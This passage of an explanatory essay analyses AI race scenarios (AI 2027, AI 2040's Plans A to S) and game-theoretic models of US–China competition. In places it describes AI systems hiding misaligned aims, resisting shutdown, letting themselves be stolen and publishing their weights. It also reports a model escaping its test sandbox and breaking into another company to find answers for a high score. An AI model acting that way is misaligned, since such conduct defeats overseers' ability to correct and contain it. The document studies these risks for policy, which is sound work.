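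For about three months, OpenBrain gives up some speed for safety while DeepCent goes as fast as it can. Strictly speaking, a race state needs at least two developers going as fast as they can, so one could say it lapses. But no agreement keeps OpenBrain from speeding up again, and it soon does.

The treaty of July 2028 is mostly a bargain between the two countries' superintelligences. DeepCent's is misaligned and secretly betrays China in return for a share of the resources in space. In the six-state model, the slowdown ending reaches safety through dominance by one developer, not through a verified pause, so it is weak evidence that rivals can leave a late-stage race by agreement.

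The safety of this outcome is also debatable. In their introduction to a podcast on *AI 2040*, the group's later plan for a slower path, Rodriguez and Cox summarize *AI 2027* as ending in extinction or "an irreversible concentration of power". On that reading, the slowdown ending avoids extinction but leads to another kind of lock-in, the concentration of power.

### What two hand-written endings can show

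AI Futures Project wrote the race ending of *AI 2027* first, repeatedly asking what would happen next and scrapping many drafts until it had a scenario it found plausible. It then wrote the slowdown ending, from roughly the same premises, to also depict a more hopeful outcome. A footnote says this ending was harder to write because it had to reach a good outcome from a rather difficult situation. The race ending is therefore a forecast, while the slowdown ending is an attempt to find the most likely way for humans to stay in control. In an epilogue quoted in *AI 202x*, AI Futures Project also calls the slowdown ending's technical assumptions about alignment optimistic.

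The slowdown ending is evidence against an inescapable outcome only if people could realistically bring it about. Max Harms of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies AI risk, doubts that they could. In MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027*, he calls the race ending the only realistic path and finds "a lot of wildly optimistic miracles" in the slowdown ending. If he is right, the slowdown ending shows little more than that an escape can be imagined.

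The race ending cannot establish that a race is inescapable either, because it leaves out most of the ways out. China's offer in November 2027 is an obvious place for a second branch, since a president who accepted it would have put the world on a path that AI 2027 doesn't describe. The failed talks of December 2027 and the President's choice in February 2028 are similar points in the slowdown ending. AI 2027 draws on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people play out a crisis, and its authors explored many other branches. But readers see only two paths, and in both of them the United States turns down a deal until superintelligence exists. This may be a sound judgment about governments, but the same people made it in both endings, so its appearing twice doesn't make it more likely to be true.

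*AI 2027* also gives no probabilities for its two endings, and it doesn't present the close votes as an estimate of the odds. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) from the research organization RAND, describes *AI 2027* as an exercise that traces one specific trajectory. The report advises governments to use forecasts to structure scenarios and plan for them, and to ask how a given choice would change the outcome. *AI 2027* shows this for one choice, the committee's, under one set of premises.

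Even the claim that the ending cannot be avoided after December 2027 is open to dispute. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, argues in *My response to AI 2027* (2025) that people would not be defenseless against the AI's final attack. He finds it implausible that, in a world that had cured cancer and aging by January 2029, nobody would have a wearable device by mid-2030 to protect them from arbitrary infections. Better defenses might not restore human control, but they would make the ending uncertain.

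Harms also thinks *AI 2027* is very wrong to give one American company a lead of three months or more over the others. In AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), two American rivals trail OpenBrain by only one month, and Agent-4 doesn't accept being shut down. In early October 2027, before the memo leaks, Agent-4 lets Chinese hackers steal a copy of it, and the copy forms an alliance with DeepCent's own AI. Late that month the President orders OpenBrain to terminate every running copy, which is more drastic than the first step of the slowdown ending but comes too late. Agent-4 spreads from China to computers around the world, and in November it publishes its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), so any government with enough computing power can run it. The decision that saved humanity in *AI 2027* no longer contains the danger,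 and the chance to contain it by a shutdown is gone before the public hears of the problem. The closer competition makes each company fear that slowing down would mean losing to a domestic rival, but it also gives the government a rival's model that looks more trustworthy to fall back on when it shuts Agent-4 down.

### The objection from chained steps

Harms also objects more generally to how AI 2027 builds its story. A scenario that always takes the most plausible next step can still be "wildly out of touch with reality" as a whole, because it leaves out surprises that are each unlikely, although some of them will almost certainly happen. Harms mentions tariffs on chips, a terrorist attack, a war over Taiwan and sudden regulation. He expects such surprises to slow AI down more than they speed it up, and he calls the scenario "unrealistically smooth".

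Even the most likely path through a scenario tree can be improbable. If a path has 20 steps and each is 90 percent likely given the ones before, the whole path has a probability of about 12 percent. It may still be more likely than any other single path, but the others together have a probability of about 88 percent.

*AI 2027* presents its scenario as one of many possible futures. Its authors defend the detail because it makes them notice questions they would otherwise miss and lets others check later who was right. In November 2025 they added a note that 2027 had been their most likely single year for artificial general intelligence, and that their medians were somewhat later. Their medians for the superhuman coder ranged from 2028 to 2030 at publication. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* gives Kokotajlo's more recent median for the full automation of AI research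 as the end of 2028. In the scenario, AI reaches superhuman skill at that research in August 2027, more than a year earlier.

The objection is weaker against the general warning than against the particular story, because many of the steps, such as the whistleblower and the February theft, could fail to happen without changing the ending. If only five of the 20 steps are essential, and each still has a 90 percent chance, the chance of all five happening is 59 percent. The essential steps probably include a fast takeoff, a close rival, evidence of misalignment too weak to settle the argument, and governments that refuse a treaty. Disputing those would be a stronger criticism than counting the steps. Harms doesn't use the objection to dismiss the danger, and in the story he considers most likely, humans lose control in 2028.

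The effect of a delay also depends on when it comes. A war over Taiwan in 2026 might postpone the superhuman coder by years without lengthening the nine months that follow it. People would have more time to prepare, but no more time to react once AI had automated coding. Only a delay during takeoff, such as a shortage of computing power for experiments, would give them more time to react. Harms expects AI research to run into such bottlenecks sooner than AI 2027 does, but expects them to slow it only slightly. AI Futures Project argues that events would unfold in much the same way in 2030 or 2035, because they depend more on the speed of takeoff than on its date.

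## AI 2040 and the plans that branch from it

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, published a second scenario, *AI 2040*, this time as a recommendation instead of a forecast. In it, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 by default. Under Plan A, the recommended course, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race, and superintelligence arrives in 2040.

*What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) summarizes the 90-page scenario and its supplements, and separates the recommendation that governments carry out Plan A from the prediction of what would happen next. In *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the text, adds that the United States makes only good choices in the story by stipulation, while other countries behave as they realistically would. *AI 2040* therefore assumes the United States' part in the 2029 deal and tries to derive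 only China's.

### From the deal to the restart

In the story, a new American president proposes the deal and China accepts. China's government worries about lost jobs, unrest and rogue AI, and about what the United States would do if it reached superintelligence first. China is also losing the race, so an enforced tie would be an improvement. For the first year both countries stop all new training runs but keep existing models in use. By the end of 2029 most of the world has joined.

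Research resumes in 2030, slowly and in public. Regulators steer companies towards bigger training runs and away from better algorithms, because a government can switch off a data center but nobody can recall a leaked algorithm.

In 2035 AI matches the top human experts in every field, and the countries stop making it more capable. They choose this level because they can probably still contain such systems without trusting them. The AIs run in guarded data centers, and AIs from other companies and countries watch everything they do. Alexander concedes that these measures would not contain a superintelligence. Vast numbers of expert-level AIs then work on alignment, and if they fail, the pause can continue indefinitely.

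Regulators loosen the limits in 2040. People hand more and more institutions to AIs, until humans can no longer shut all the AIs down. Plan A therefore has a point of no return too, but people cross it deliberately, after years of collecting evidence that the AIs are trustworthy. Alexander writes that the quick restart in 2040 serves the narrative, and that if the AIs asked for more time, until 2100, to be sure, people should give it to them.

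### Five plans and their odds

Plan A is one of five branches that start from the same decision point in 2029. The table gives the authors' estimates as Hamamoto reports them. C+ is a variant of Plan C.

| Plan | What the United States does | Time from automated coding to AI that could take over | Chance of avoiding a takeover | Chance that the plan happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Agrees on a verified slowdown with China | 6 years | 72% | 3–15% |
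| B | Sabotages Chinese AI and spends the extra lead on safety | 2–3 years | 50% | 8–15% |
| C+ | Slows its own companies by law | 1.5 years | 45% | 8–25% |
| C | Lets the leading company spend some of its lead on safety | 1.1 years | 40% | 10–20% |
| D | Races at nearly full speed | 1 year | 25% | 25–50% |
| S | Agrees with China and others on an indefinite halt | No estimate | No estimate | No separate estimate |

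Eli Lifland, one of the six authors, made the estimates in the third and fourth columns, assuming that each plan starts in early 2029. He has little confidence in the exact numbers but is confident that Plan A is much better than B, C or D. The last column shows the range across five authors, all of whom consider Plan D the most likely. The episode summary for *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* gives 5 to 20 percent for Plan A "or something like it".

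On these figures, no branch makes a takeover certain, since even a race at nearly full speed has a one in four chance of avoiding it. If diplomacy moved ten percentage points of probability from Plan D to Plan A, the overall chance of a takeover would fall by 4.7 points.

In Plan D, which needs no trigger, the president promises light regulation, AI automates coding in early 2030, and superintelligence follows in early 2031, slightly later than the headline date. For what happens next, *AI 2040* refers readers to the race ending of *AI 2027*.

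Plans B and C can be a president's first choice or the backup when talks fail. In the scenarios, the talks fail because China won't accept a deal unless it can inspect American compliance, which the United States won't allow. In Plan C, the leading company then pauses reluctantly, its competitors catch up, and automated research resumes, much as in the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*. In Plan B, the president merges the major American companies into a single project. Cyberattacks on China escalate to physical sabotage, and by 2031 the president must either hand control to the AIs or move closer to war.

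Plans A and S both begin with a deal that includes inspection. They are nearly the same for the first year, because in both plans the countries locate their chips and stop new training. Governments could therefore stop first and decide in 2030 whether to restart. Plan A can also become something like Plan S later if the pause of 2035 never ends. Both plans branch back to the race if the agreement collapses.

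The best time to leave the race is 2029, before AI does most of the research. The United States would have to give up its lead and let foreign inspectors into its data centers. A company or country that slows down alone later has only a few months before its rivals catch up. The last option is an emergency shutdown. Kokotajlo says that in quite a few of the about 100 war games his group has run, the United States and China agreed to unplug their data centers, but usually too late, after a superintelligent AI had gone rogue.

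### How each side would check the other

Plan A requires each of the two governments to be able to find the other's chips, but it doesn't require them to trust each other. Companies that bought more than 10,000 H100-equivalents (the H100 is a common Nvidia AI chip) are the first to declare them. Within a year, the accounts cover every company with more than 0.001 percent of the world's AI computing power, or about 2,800 H100-equivalents. Investigators can't trace about 1 percent of sales. They find half of the missing chips with satellite images, and the governments offer cash and amnesty for the rest.

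Even 1 percent of the total would be 2.8 million chips, if 2,800 chips are 0.001 percent. Alexander, who uses a figure of 1.5 percent, reports the authors' calculation that a secret project of that size would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. This assumes that nobody finds a way to build superintelligence with far less computing power. A reader raised that possibility in the comments on *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, and the reply was that such sudden jumps in efficiency seem to have been rare.

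Inspectors must also know what the declared chips are doing. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) finds that they could start visiting data centers immediately to count chips and install cameras. Checking what the chips compute takes longer. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), which uses deliberately pessimistic assumptions, concludes that governments could verify rules for data centers within a few years if they made a serious effort. One scheme would require governments to build and install special hardware. Alexander expects the monitoring technology for Plan A to take one or two years. In Plan D the takeoff lasts about a year, so a government that starts this work only once AI has automated coding will probably finish too late. Plan A avoids the problem by stopping all training in the first year, which is easier to check than a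 limit on training.

From 2030, companies publish almost everything that happens in the data centers where they train AI, while customers' conversations stay private. Outsiders can then look for dangerous methods or hidden loyalties in a model. Publication also reduces the reward for racing, because rivals see each new algorithm too. *Total research transparency would be nice* supports the idea but calls it "a very tall order", because governments would have to force it on some of the world's most powerful companies.

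The last safeguard is "mutually assured compute destruction". The United States builds its new data centers in Mongolia, within China's reach, and China builds its own in Canada. If either side cheats, the other can destroy the cheater's chips without attacking its homeland. Each side's chips also need regular permission from the other to keep running. This is meant to return both countries to roughly the computing power they had before the deal.

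### A stricter agreement

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose stopping earlier. Their agreement, written at MIRI, would halt dangerous advances in AI but keep today's safe applications available. The halt would end when development can continue without catastrophic risks, including extinction, conflict between states and malicious use. Unlike Plan A, the agreement doesn't include advancing to expert-level AI between 2030 and 2035, so it doesn't depend on anyone's ability to contain such systems.

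Plan S describes how such a halt might go. Governments ban research into better algorithms, and data centers switch from training models to serving customers, which roughly doubles the amount of AI available to users. Secret projects appear, but AI research becomes as taboo as human cloning, and progress is at least ten times slower than before.

*AI 2040* is sympathetic to Plan S and says it might be better than the paper's own plan. Plan S is simpler, so regulators are less likely to get it wrong. The paper's main objection is that even a well-run halt could plausibly collapse within about a decade, and alignment researchers would have made less progress by then because they had only weaker AIs to study and work with. The choice depends largely on whether researchers need more capable AI to solve alignment. If they can solve it with today's models, Scher and colleagues' approach avoids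 an unnecessary risk.

### Why the authors expect a race to end in loss of control

Kokotajlo thinks that under current race conditions AIs are more likely than not to turn on people. He argues that developers can keep today's models roughly under control because they have had time to learn how the models fail and because the models aren't very smart. In a takeoff, the newest system might use a method that another AI invented the week before, and people would depend on the AIs to explain research they could no longer follow. A misaligned AI that understood its situation could hide its aims until it no longer needed to, so testing might never reveal the most dangerous failures.

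He also cites an incident in 2026, when OpenAI was testing a model on a hard hacking problem. The model escaped from its test environment through previously unknown software flaws and broke into another company, Hugging Face, to look for the answers. Its only goal was apparently a high score. Kokotajlo expects worse from future AIs with goals that take months or years to achieve.

The incident shows that a model can break out of its confinement in pursuit of an unintended goal, but not how often a faster race would end in a takeover. The authors' estimates of the takeover risk under Plan D range from 45 percent (Ryan Greenblatt) to 90 percent (Kokotajlo). Under Plan C, Greenblatt puts the risk at roughly 20 percent and Kokotajlo at roughly 70 percent. In an earlier ranking of similar plans, Greenblatt (2025) estimated the risk at 7 percent with strong international cooperation and 75 percent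 with almost no safety effort. "More likely than not" is therefore the judgment of most of the group, not the result of a model of the race.

### What to do if China says no

A month after publishing Plan A, AI Futures Project changed its mind about where to begin. *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that the United States regulate its own companies first and then try to extend the rules abroad. This would slow China as well, because Chinese companies learn from American models and steal some of the algorithms behind them.

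The simplest proposal is a temporary ban on improving frontier models. A longer-lasting rule would require companies to use, for example, 70 percent of their computing power for outside customers and 25 percent for published safety research, leaving 5 percent for making AI more capable. Instead of that rule, the government could forbid companies to automate research with any model less than nine months old. The most ambitious proposal is a legal limit on risk, enforced by external assessors stationed at each company.

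In the group's illustration of the risk limit, a full-speed takeoff lasts 18 months and has a 75 percent chance of ending in an irreversible AI takeover. Regulation cuts this chance to about 40 percent while keeping the United States ahead of China. The group says that, with three leading companies, this means an average risk of roughly 1 percent per company per month. If the risks are independent, three companies at that rate would reach a total risk of 40 percent in 17 months. But regulation is supposed to make the takeoff longer, and over three years the same monthly limit would permit a total risk of 66 percent. So a limit of this type needs to cap the total risk over the whole takeoff, or become stricter as the takeoff gets longer.

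### Whether the deal would hold

Friedman points out in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that AI 2040's own analysis gives the agreement a roughly 48 percent chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years. At a constant rate, that is about 6 percent a year. The agreement would then have a slightly less than even chance of lasting from 2029 to 2040, and a 27 percent chance of lasting 20 years.

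Alexander also considers collapse the main danger of going too slowly. He notes that the nuclear treaties START and New START lasted for decades before they lapsed, while the Iran nuclear deal barely survived two years. He proposes finishing the work within a decade or two. How long a pause can safely last also depends on how fast the response window shrinks. This window is the time a country has to detect and answer a secret advance before the advance becomes decisive.

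Tom Davidson argues in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* that a collapse of the deal could leave the world worse off than if there had been no deal. Plan A holds back software while computing power grows about 100 times by 2033 and another 100 times by 2040. Each tenfold increase in computing power is estimated to make an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, about five times faster. A race that restarted in 2033, after two such increases, would run 25 times faster, so a takeoff that would have lasted a year would take two weeks. If the race restarted in 2040, after four increases, it would run about 600 times faster, and the same takeoff would take less than a day.

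Mutually assured compute destruction is meant to solve this problem, but Davidson doubts that a government would carry out the threat. If the United States cheated and China destroyed the American data centers, China would expect to lose its own in return. Both countries would then fall back on stored chips, which match their holdings before the deal, and China's computing power would drop from more than half of America's to a tenth. To prevent a rapid restart, each side would also have to destroy the other's chip factories and robots, which by then make up most of the economy. One remedy he suggests is to let reliable AI systems bomb the data centers without human approval, but then the safeguard against untrustworthy AI would depend on trusting AI.

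Davidson would instead start by freezing the supply of chips and letting software improve slowly. If that proved unsafe, governments could add chips later, whereas they would be very reluctant to destroy chips they already had. But software leaks to secret projects more easily, and AI made more capable through new software may be harder to understand. In response, *Additional research for Plan A* accepts that a version based on limiting computing power might be easier to enforce. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* still defends building more chips under a deal, provided that governments prepare in advance for its breakdown. Such preparation would make it possible to destroy the chips, but it doesn't resolve Davidson's main doubt, which is whether a government would be willing to order it.

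### Whether anyone would sign it

Friedman's main complaint is that a scenario meant to test a policy "cannot simply stipulate the political transformation on which that policy depends". A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project announcement argues more concretely that the deal requires politicians who believe that companies are racing towards superintelligence and that this is inseparable from relations with China. Most politicians, in the reader's view, see AI and China as separate subjects.

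Kokotajlo replies that he never expected the deal to happen by default, and that governments can change course quickly. In 2026 the Trump administration went from opposing AI regulation in general to ordering a halt to the deployment of one of Anthropic's models. He also recalls that the United States and the Soviet Union became allies after Germany invaded the Soviet Union. These examples show that governments can reverse course, but his war games suggest that they tend to do so too late.

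China's consent is also uncertain. Kokotajlo thinks its leaders probably don't take loss of control very seriously and believe that time is on their side. He still guesses that the United States is less likely to want a deal, because it is ahead. Chip smuggling might prevent an agreement even if both countries wanted one, since a government that doesn't know where its own chips are can't prove it is complying.

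The same reader asks why a government that feared superintelligence would leave it to private companies. American presidents have legal powers to take over industries, and a takeover might be popular with voters who dislike AI companies. In Plan B the president does take control of the merged project, which leads to conflict with China, so the reader is not quite right that the scenario omits this possibility. It does omit a branch in which a government takes over its companies and then signs a deal. A single national project would be easier to halt than several competing companies, but it would also put the most powerful AI under one leader's command, which is one of the outcomes Plan A is designed to prevent.

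### What slowing down would cost

Even a deal that held would have drawbacks. Alexander says AI might help reduce other dangers, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics. He expects that at some point further delay would add more risk from these than it removed from AI. As chips and algorithms improve, people may also be able to train dangerous AI on a university laboratory's hardware. Preventing that could require intrusive policing or slowing economic progress in general. He concludes that a delay should last decades at most.

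The authors reply that progress under their slowdown would still be faster than anything in history, with the economy growing by about 50 percent in 2032 alone. Hamamoto reports that the economic commentator James Pethokoukis considers such growth close to fantasy. If Pethokoukis is right, people would give up more by waiting than the authors suggest, because there would be less new wealth to compensate them. But AI that has so little effect on growth might also be less dangerous, which would leave less reason to wait.

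Plan A also weakens the strategic position of the United States, because China nearly catches up in computing power and gets access to every published algorithm. Davidson fears that China would be more likely to win a race that began after the deal collapsed, and that its victory could produce a single global dictator. He still thinks Plan A lowers the risk of an AI takeover by much more than it raises the risk of Chinese dominance.

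## Two-country games in which racing is or is not the only stable outcome

Whether the United States and China would sign a deal like Plan A, and keep it, depends on what each expects to gain by racing. Several authors have modeled these expectations as payoffs and worked out which pairs of choices are stable equilibria. Their answers conflict. In one model, both countries stop if the possible catastrophe is bad enough, while in another the size of the catastrophe makes no difference.

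### Cutting corners to finish first

Most of this work builds on *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016). In the paper's model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety finishes first. Its AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI succeeds, where *e* measures enmity. When *e* is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

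Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, and that all choose the same safety level. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning instead of a rival is worth *s* × *e*. But the team had a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway, and in that case it has added ε to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when

*s* = µ/(*en*),

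or at full safety if this comes to more than 1. So teams take fewer precautions when there are more of them, when they dislike each other more, and when skill matters less than corner-cutting.

More information makes things worse. The table gives the chance of disaster when µ is 2 and enmity is 1.

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
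| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take risks. When all teams have full information, the leader can take only as many precautions as its lead over the second team allows, because taking more would tempt the second team to overtake it. A smaller lead therefore makes the race more dangerous.

One exception is that full information can be safer than private information when both µ and enmity are low. Another is that extra teams sometimes make the race safer when teams know only their own capability. With enmity at 0.5 and µ at 5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3 percent to about 1.3 percent. This happens because only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against more rivals.

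In this model, reducing enmity between teams always lowers the risk. With five teams that know nothing, halving enmity cuts the risk from 60 to 20 percent. The model can show how recklessly teams race, but every team builds AI as soon as it can, with no option to stop.

### Four worlds

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, by Edward Roussel and colleagues, adds that option. In its game, two countries, a frontrunner and a laggard, each choose once between pausing and racing towards superintelligence. The chance of catastrophe is 15 percent if the winner raced and zero if it paused. Roussel and colleagues base the 15 percent on surveys of AI researchers, including one of more than 2,700 people in which between 38 and 51 percent saw at least a 10 percent chance of such an outcome.

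A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage. If *W* = 1, the winner takes everything. Both countries lose *C* in a catastrophe, whoever caused it, and *C* can be larger than 1.

In this game, someone still wins if both countries pause, because the "pause" is a slower route to superintelligence on which the safety work always succeeds. This makes pausing look better than it would if the safety work could fail.

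The chance of winning depends on the frontrunner's lead, Δ, and on σ, which measures uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence. If both countries make the same choice, the frontrunner wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−Δ/σ)). Racing while the rival pauses has the same effect as adding 0.15 to one's lead. If the two countries are equal and σ is 0.1, racing against a paused rival raises a country's chance of winning from 50 to 82 percent.

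Each country has two thresholds for *C*. Above the cooperation threshold, it prefers to pause if its rival pauses. Above the unilateral threshold, it prefers to pause even if its rival races. If *P* is the country's own chance of winning when both make the same choice, *s* is the racer's safety level of 0.85, and *B* = (1 − *s*)/σ, then

cooperation threshold = *W*/(1 − *s*) × (1 − exp(−*B*)) × (1 − *P*) − 1

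unilateral threshold = *sW*/(1 − *s*) × (exp(*B*) − 1) × (1 − *P*) − 1.

Both are higher for the laggard, which wins less often and so has more to gain from a gamble.

For two equal countries with *W* = 1 and σ = 0.1, the thresholds are 1.59 and 8.86. The table shows what country A can expect for three values of *C*.

| Choices | *C* = 1 | *C* = 3 | *C* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
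| A races, B pauses | 0.57 | 0.33 | −0.53 |
| Both race | 0.28 | −0.03 | −1.08 |
| A pauses, B races | 0.06 | −0.19 | −1.04 |

In the world that Roussel and colleagues call Preemption, *C* is 1 and the game is a prisoner's dilemma, so racing is the only stable outcome. In Trust, *C* is 3 and each country prefers to match the other's choice, so a joint pause and a joint race are both stable. In Safe Harmony, *C* is 10 and each country pauses whatever the other does.

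So a fairly small change of belief makes a pause possible. Both governments have to go from thinking that a catastrophe is as far below defeat as victory is above it to thinking that a catastrophe is at least 1.6 times as far below. But this makes a pause stable only once both have chosen it. To make the race unstable, they would have to put *C* at almost 9.

Changing either of two other beliefs is also enough to move the two countries from Preemption to Trust. With *C* still at 1, lowering the winner's advantage to 0.7 reduces the cooperation threshold to 0.81, and raising σ to 0.2 reduces it to 0.76.

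The fourth world, Subversion, requires a clear leader. A leader ahead by 0.2 would win 88 percent of equal contests. It pauses whatever the laggard does once *C* exceeds 1.35, but the laggard keeps racing against a paused leader until *C* exceeds 3.56. Between these values, the leader pauses and the laggard tries to overtake it.

A higher risk from racing can make it harder for one country to pause alone, even as it makes cooperation easier. If racing carried a 30 percent risk instead of 15, the cooperation threshold for equal countries would fall to 0.58, but the unilateral threshold would rise to about 21. In the model, safety reduces speed, so a country that takes twice the risk also gets twice the boost and gives up more by pausing alone.

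Roussel and colleagues argue that governments' estimates of *C* are rising. They cite the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, which drew over 30,000 signatures; the declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park that year; and the AI safety institutes that followed. These are evidence of concern, but a government gives up far less by signing a declaration or founding an institute than by dropping out of a race, so we can't infer from them whether any government's *C* is above 1.59.

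### A catastrophe that deters nobody

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, by the finance scholar David Tan, reaches a much bleaker conclusion. Two countries are already racing to deploy AGI worth *V*. Deployment costs *I* and goes safely with probability π. Otherwise both countries suffer a catastrophe that costs each of them *D*. If the follower gets nothing from a safe deployment, the payoffs are

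leader: π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*

follower: −(1 − π)*D*.

The catastrophe term is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a country compares leading with following. Leading is better whenever *V* exceeds *I*/π, however large *D* is.

Suppose that π is 0.85, *I* is 10, *D* is 100 and *V* is 20. The leader expects to lose 8 and the follower expects to lose 15, so each country wants to deploy first, even though it expects to lose by deploying. If *D* is 1,000, the leader expects to lose 143 and the follower 150, and the difference is still 7.

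Tan calls the range of values in which this happens the "suicide region". In the example, it runs from 11.8, where leading becomes better than following, to 29.4, where deployment becomes worthwhile in its own right. A larger *D* raises only the upper limit, so the region grows as the catastrophe gets worse.

Fear of a catastrophe can even speed up the race. If a country thinks it would deploy more safely than its rival, it sees an extra benefit in going first, equal to *D* times the difference between their chances of safe deployment. With *D* at 100 and *I* at 10, a country that puts its own chance at 90 percent and its rival's at 80 percent would want to go first if AGI had any economic value. Tan therefore doubts that a "warning shot", a limited AI disaster, would slow anyone down unless it led to new rules. In the four-worlds game, however, the same disaster could end a forced race by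 raising *C*.

One of Tan's two proposals for restoring restraint is private liability. A developer would deposit money before deployment and forfeit it if it deployed without independent safety certification. Because only the leader can lose the deposit, this cost doesn't cancel. For the leader to deploy only when doing so benefits the two countries combined, the liability has to be 2*D*, and Tan concedes that nobody could post twice the cost of a global catastrophe. Smaller sums still help. In the example, a liability of 50 would make following slightly better than leading.

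The other remedy is to share the prize. If the follower were guaranteed 37.5 percent of the value, the leader in the example would wait as long as under the full liability. The required share rises towards one half as *D* grows. But both remedies need an enforcer. A country that has just won complete dominance could refuse to share, and Tan's game assumes that the winner gets such dominance.

### Why the two models disagree

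Much of the disagreement comes from different assumptions about what a country gains by holding back. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, the winner's safety level determines the risk, so a country that pauses makes the world safer whenever it wins. If both pause, the risk falls from 15 percent to zero. In Tan's model, the risk is the same whoever deploys, and the follower can't reduce it by waiting.

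The same cancellation nearly occurs in the four-worlds game once the rival is racing. For equal countries, pausing alone lowers the risk of catastrophe only from 15 to 12.3 percent, because the racing rival wins 82 percent of the time. With a reduction of just 2.7 percentage points, *C* has little effect on the choice, which helps explain why the unilateral threshold is as high as 8.86. If the paused country had no chance of winning, its pause would not reduce the risk at all.

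The other difference is timing. Tan compares leading with following, which both assume that somebody deploys, and leaves out the outcome in which nobody does. If that outcome is worth zero, a country in the example that expects its rival to wait will also wait, because deploying would lose 8. Waiting together is then stable, and so is rushing, as in the world of Trust. Tan's discussion of nuclear deterrence supports this reading. In a nuclear standoff, a side that waits survives, so its payoff from waiting is zero, and Tan finds that a larger *D* then discourages a first strike.

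Tan omits the third outcome because the race is already under way and the rival's acceleration is "the default". An earlier RAND model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon starts before the race, when both sides can still choose whether to cooperate. In that model, restraint can be stable if the harm from misalignment exceeds the first mover's advantage.

There is a reasonable case for Tan's assumption. Suppose both countries expect *V* to pass 29.4 next year. Each knows that the other will want to deploy at that point, so it does better to deploy a little earlier. The other can foresee this and deploy earlier still, and so on back to the point where *V* is 11.8 and leading is no better than following. The countries could avoid this if they could bind themselves to wait until safety research had made deployment safe. Without such a commitment, a pause that is stable today may break down because the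 countries expect somebody to deploy eventually.

So a government should rely more on the four-worlds game while its rival could still choose not to deploy, and more on Tan's model once the rival is certain to deploy. Neither model can be used to predict when that change will happen, because neither includes the point after which the rival can no longer be persuaded.

### The case that racing is against a country's own interest

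In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue that a country shouldn't race even if it cares only about itself. They start from the payoffs that supporters of racing seem to have in mind and revise them three times. They intend only the order of the payoffs to matter.

| | Both hold back | Race alone | Both race | Hold back alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supporters' view | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
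| After counting more risks | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| After doubting dominance | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| After adding cooperation | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

One reason to assign a lower value to a joint race is that misaligned AI is only one of the dangers. Someone could misuse an obedient AGI, a rival could start a war to stop it from being completed, or people could gradually hand over so much to AI that they lose control without any rebellion. Solving alignment doesn't remove these risks, and the laws and agreements that might reduce them take time. A race also makes safety research less useful, because a test that shows a model is dangerous does little to help a developer that can't risk stopping.

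The second revision concerns the prize, which supporters of racing expect to be a "decisive strategic advantage", large enough for the winner to dominate everyone else. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that this may require a very long lead, which would be hard to keep when other states can steal models or sabotage data centers. They don't consider these points conclusive, since AI might also improve the leader's security.

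In the third row, racing alone is now worth the same as mutual restraint, so they say that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. This is less of a change than they suggest, because a country that races still does as well as one that holds back if its rival holds back, and better if its rival races. Only the last step, in which cooperation raises the value of mutual restraint from 3 to 5, gives a country a positive reason to hold back. Their conclusion therefore depends mostly on how much cooperation could achieve, and it needs agreements that countries can monitor and enforce.

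They also argue that a country's own racing makes its rival more likely to race, so the belief that a race is inevitable can be self-fulfilling. This is the strongest part of their case, because here they deny that the rival's choice is fixed. They take no position on whether a country should race against a rival that will race no matter what. Tan models that situation, so the two papers contradict each other less directly than their conclusions suggest.

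In a follow-up paper, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) doubt that the two governments are racing yet. At least in public, China isn't obviously talking or acting as if it wants to reach superintelligence first. The United States has repeatedly loosened its export controls, for example by allowing sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China under certain conditions. There is also none of the secrecy that marked the nuclear arms race. But Rendall and colleagues also quote President Trump's statement that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

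If they are right, the two governments may still be in a game where restraint is an option. This applies less to companies, which can be racing while their governments are not.

### How a race without agreements might end

*Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* (2025), by Alex Amadori and colleagues, looks at the last stage of a race between superpowers. They assume that countries have not set up an international mechanism that can prevent dangerous AI. If it then proves feasible to build AI that confers an overwhelming advantage, they see three possible outcomes: one superpower achieves unchallengeable dominance, a superpower about to lose starts a major war, or people lose control of the AI.

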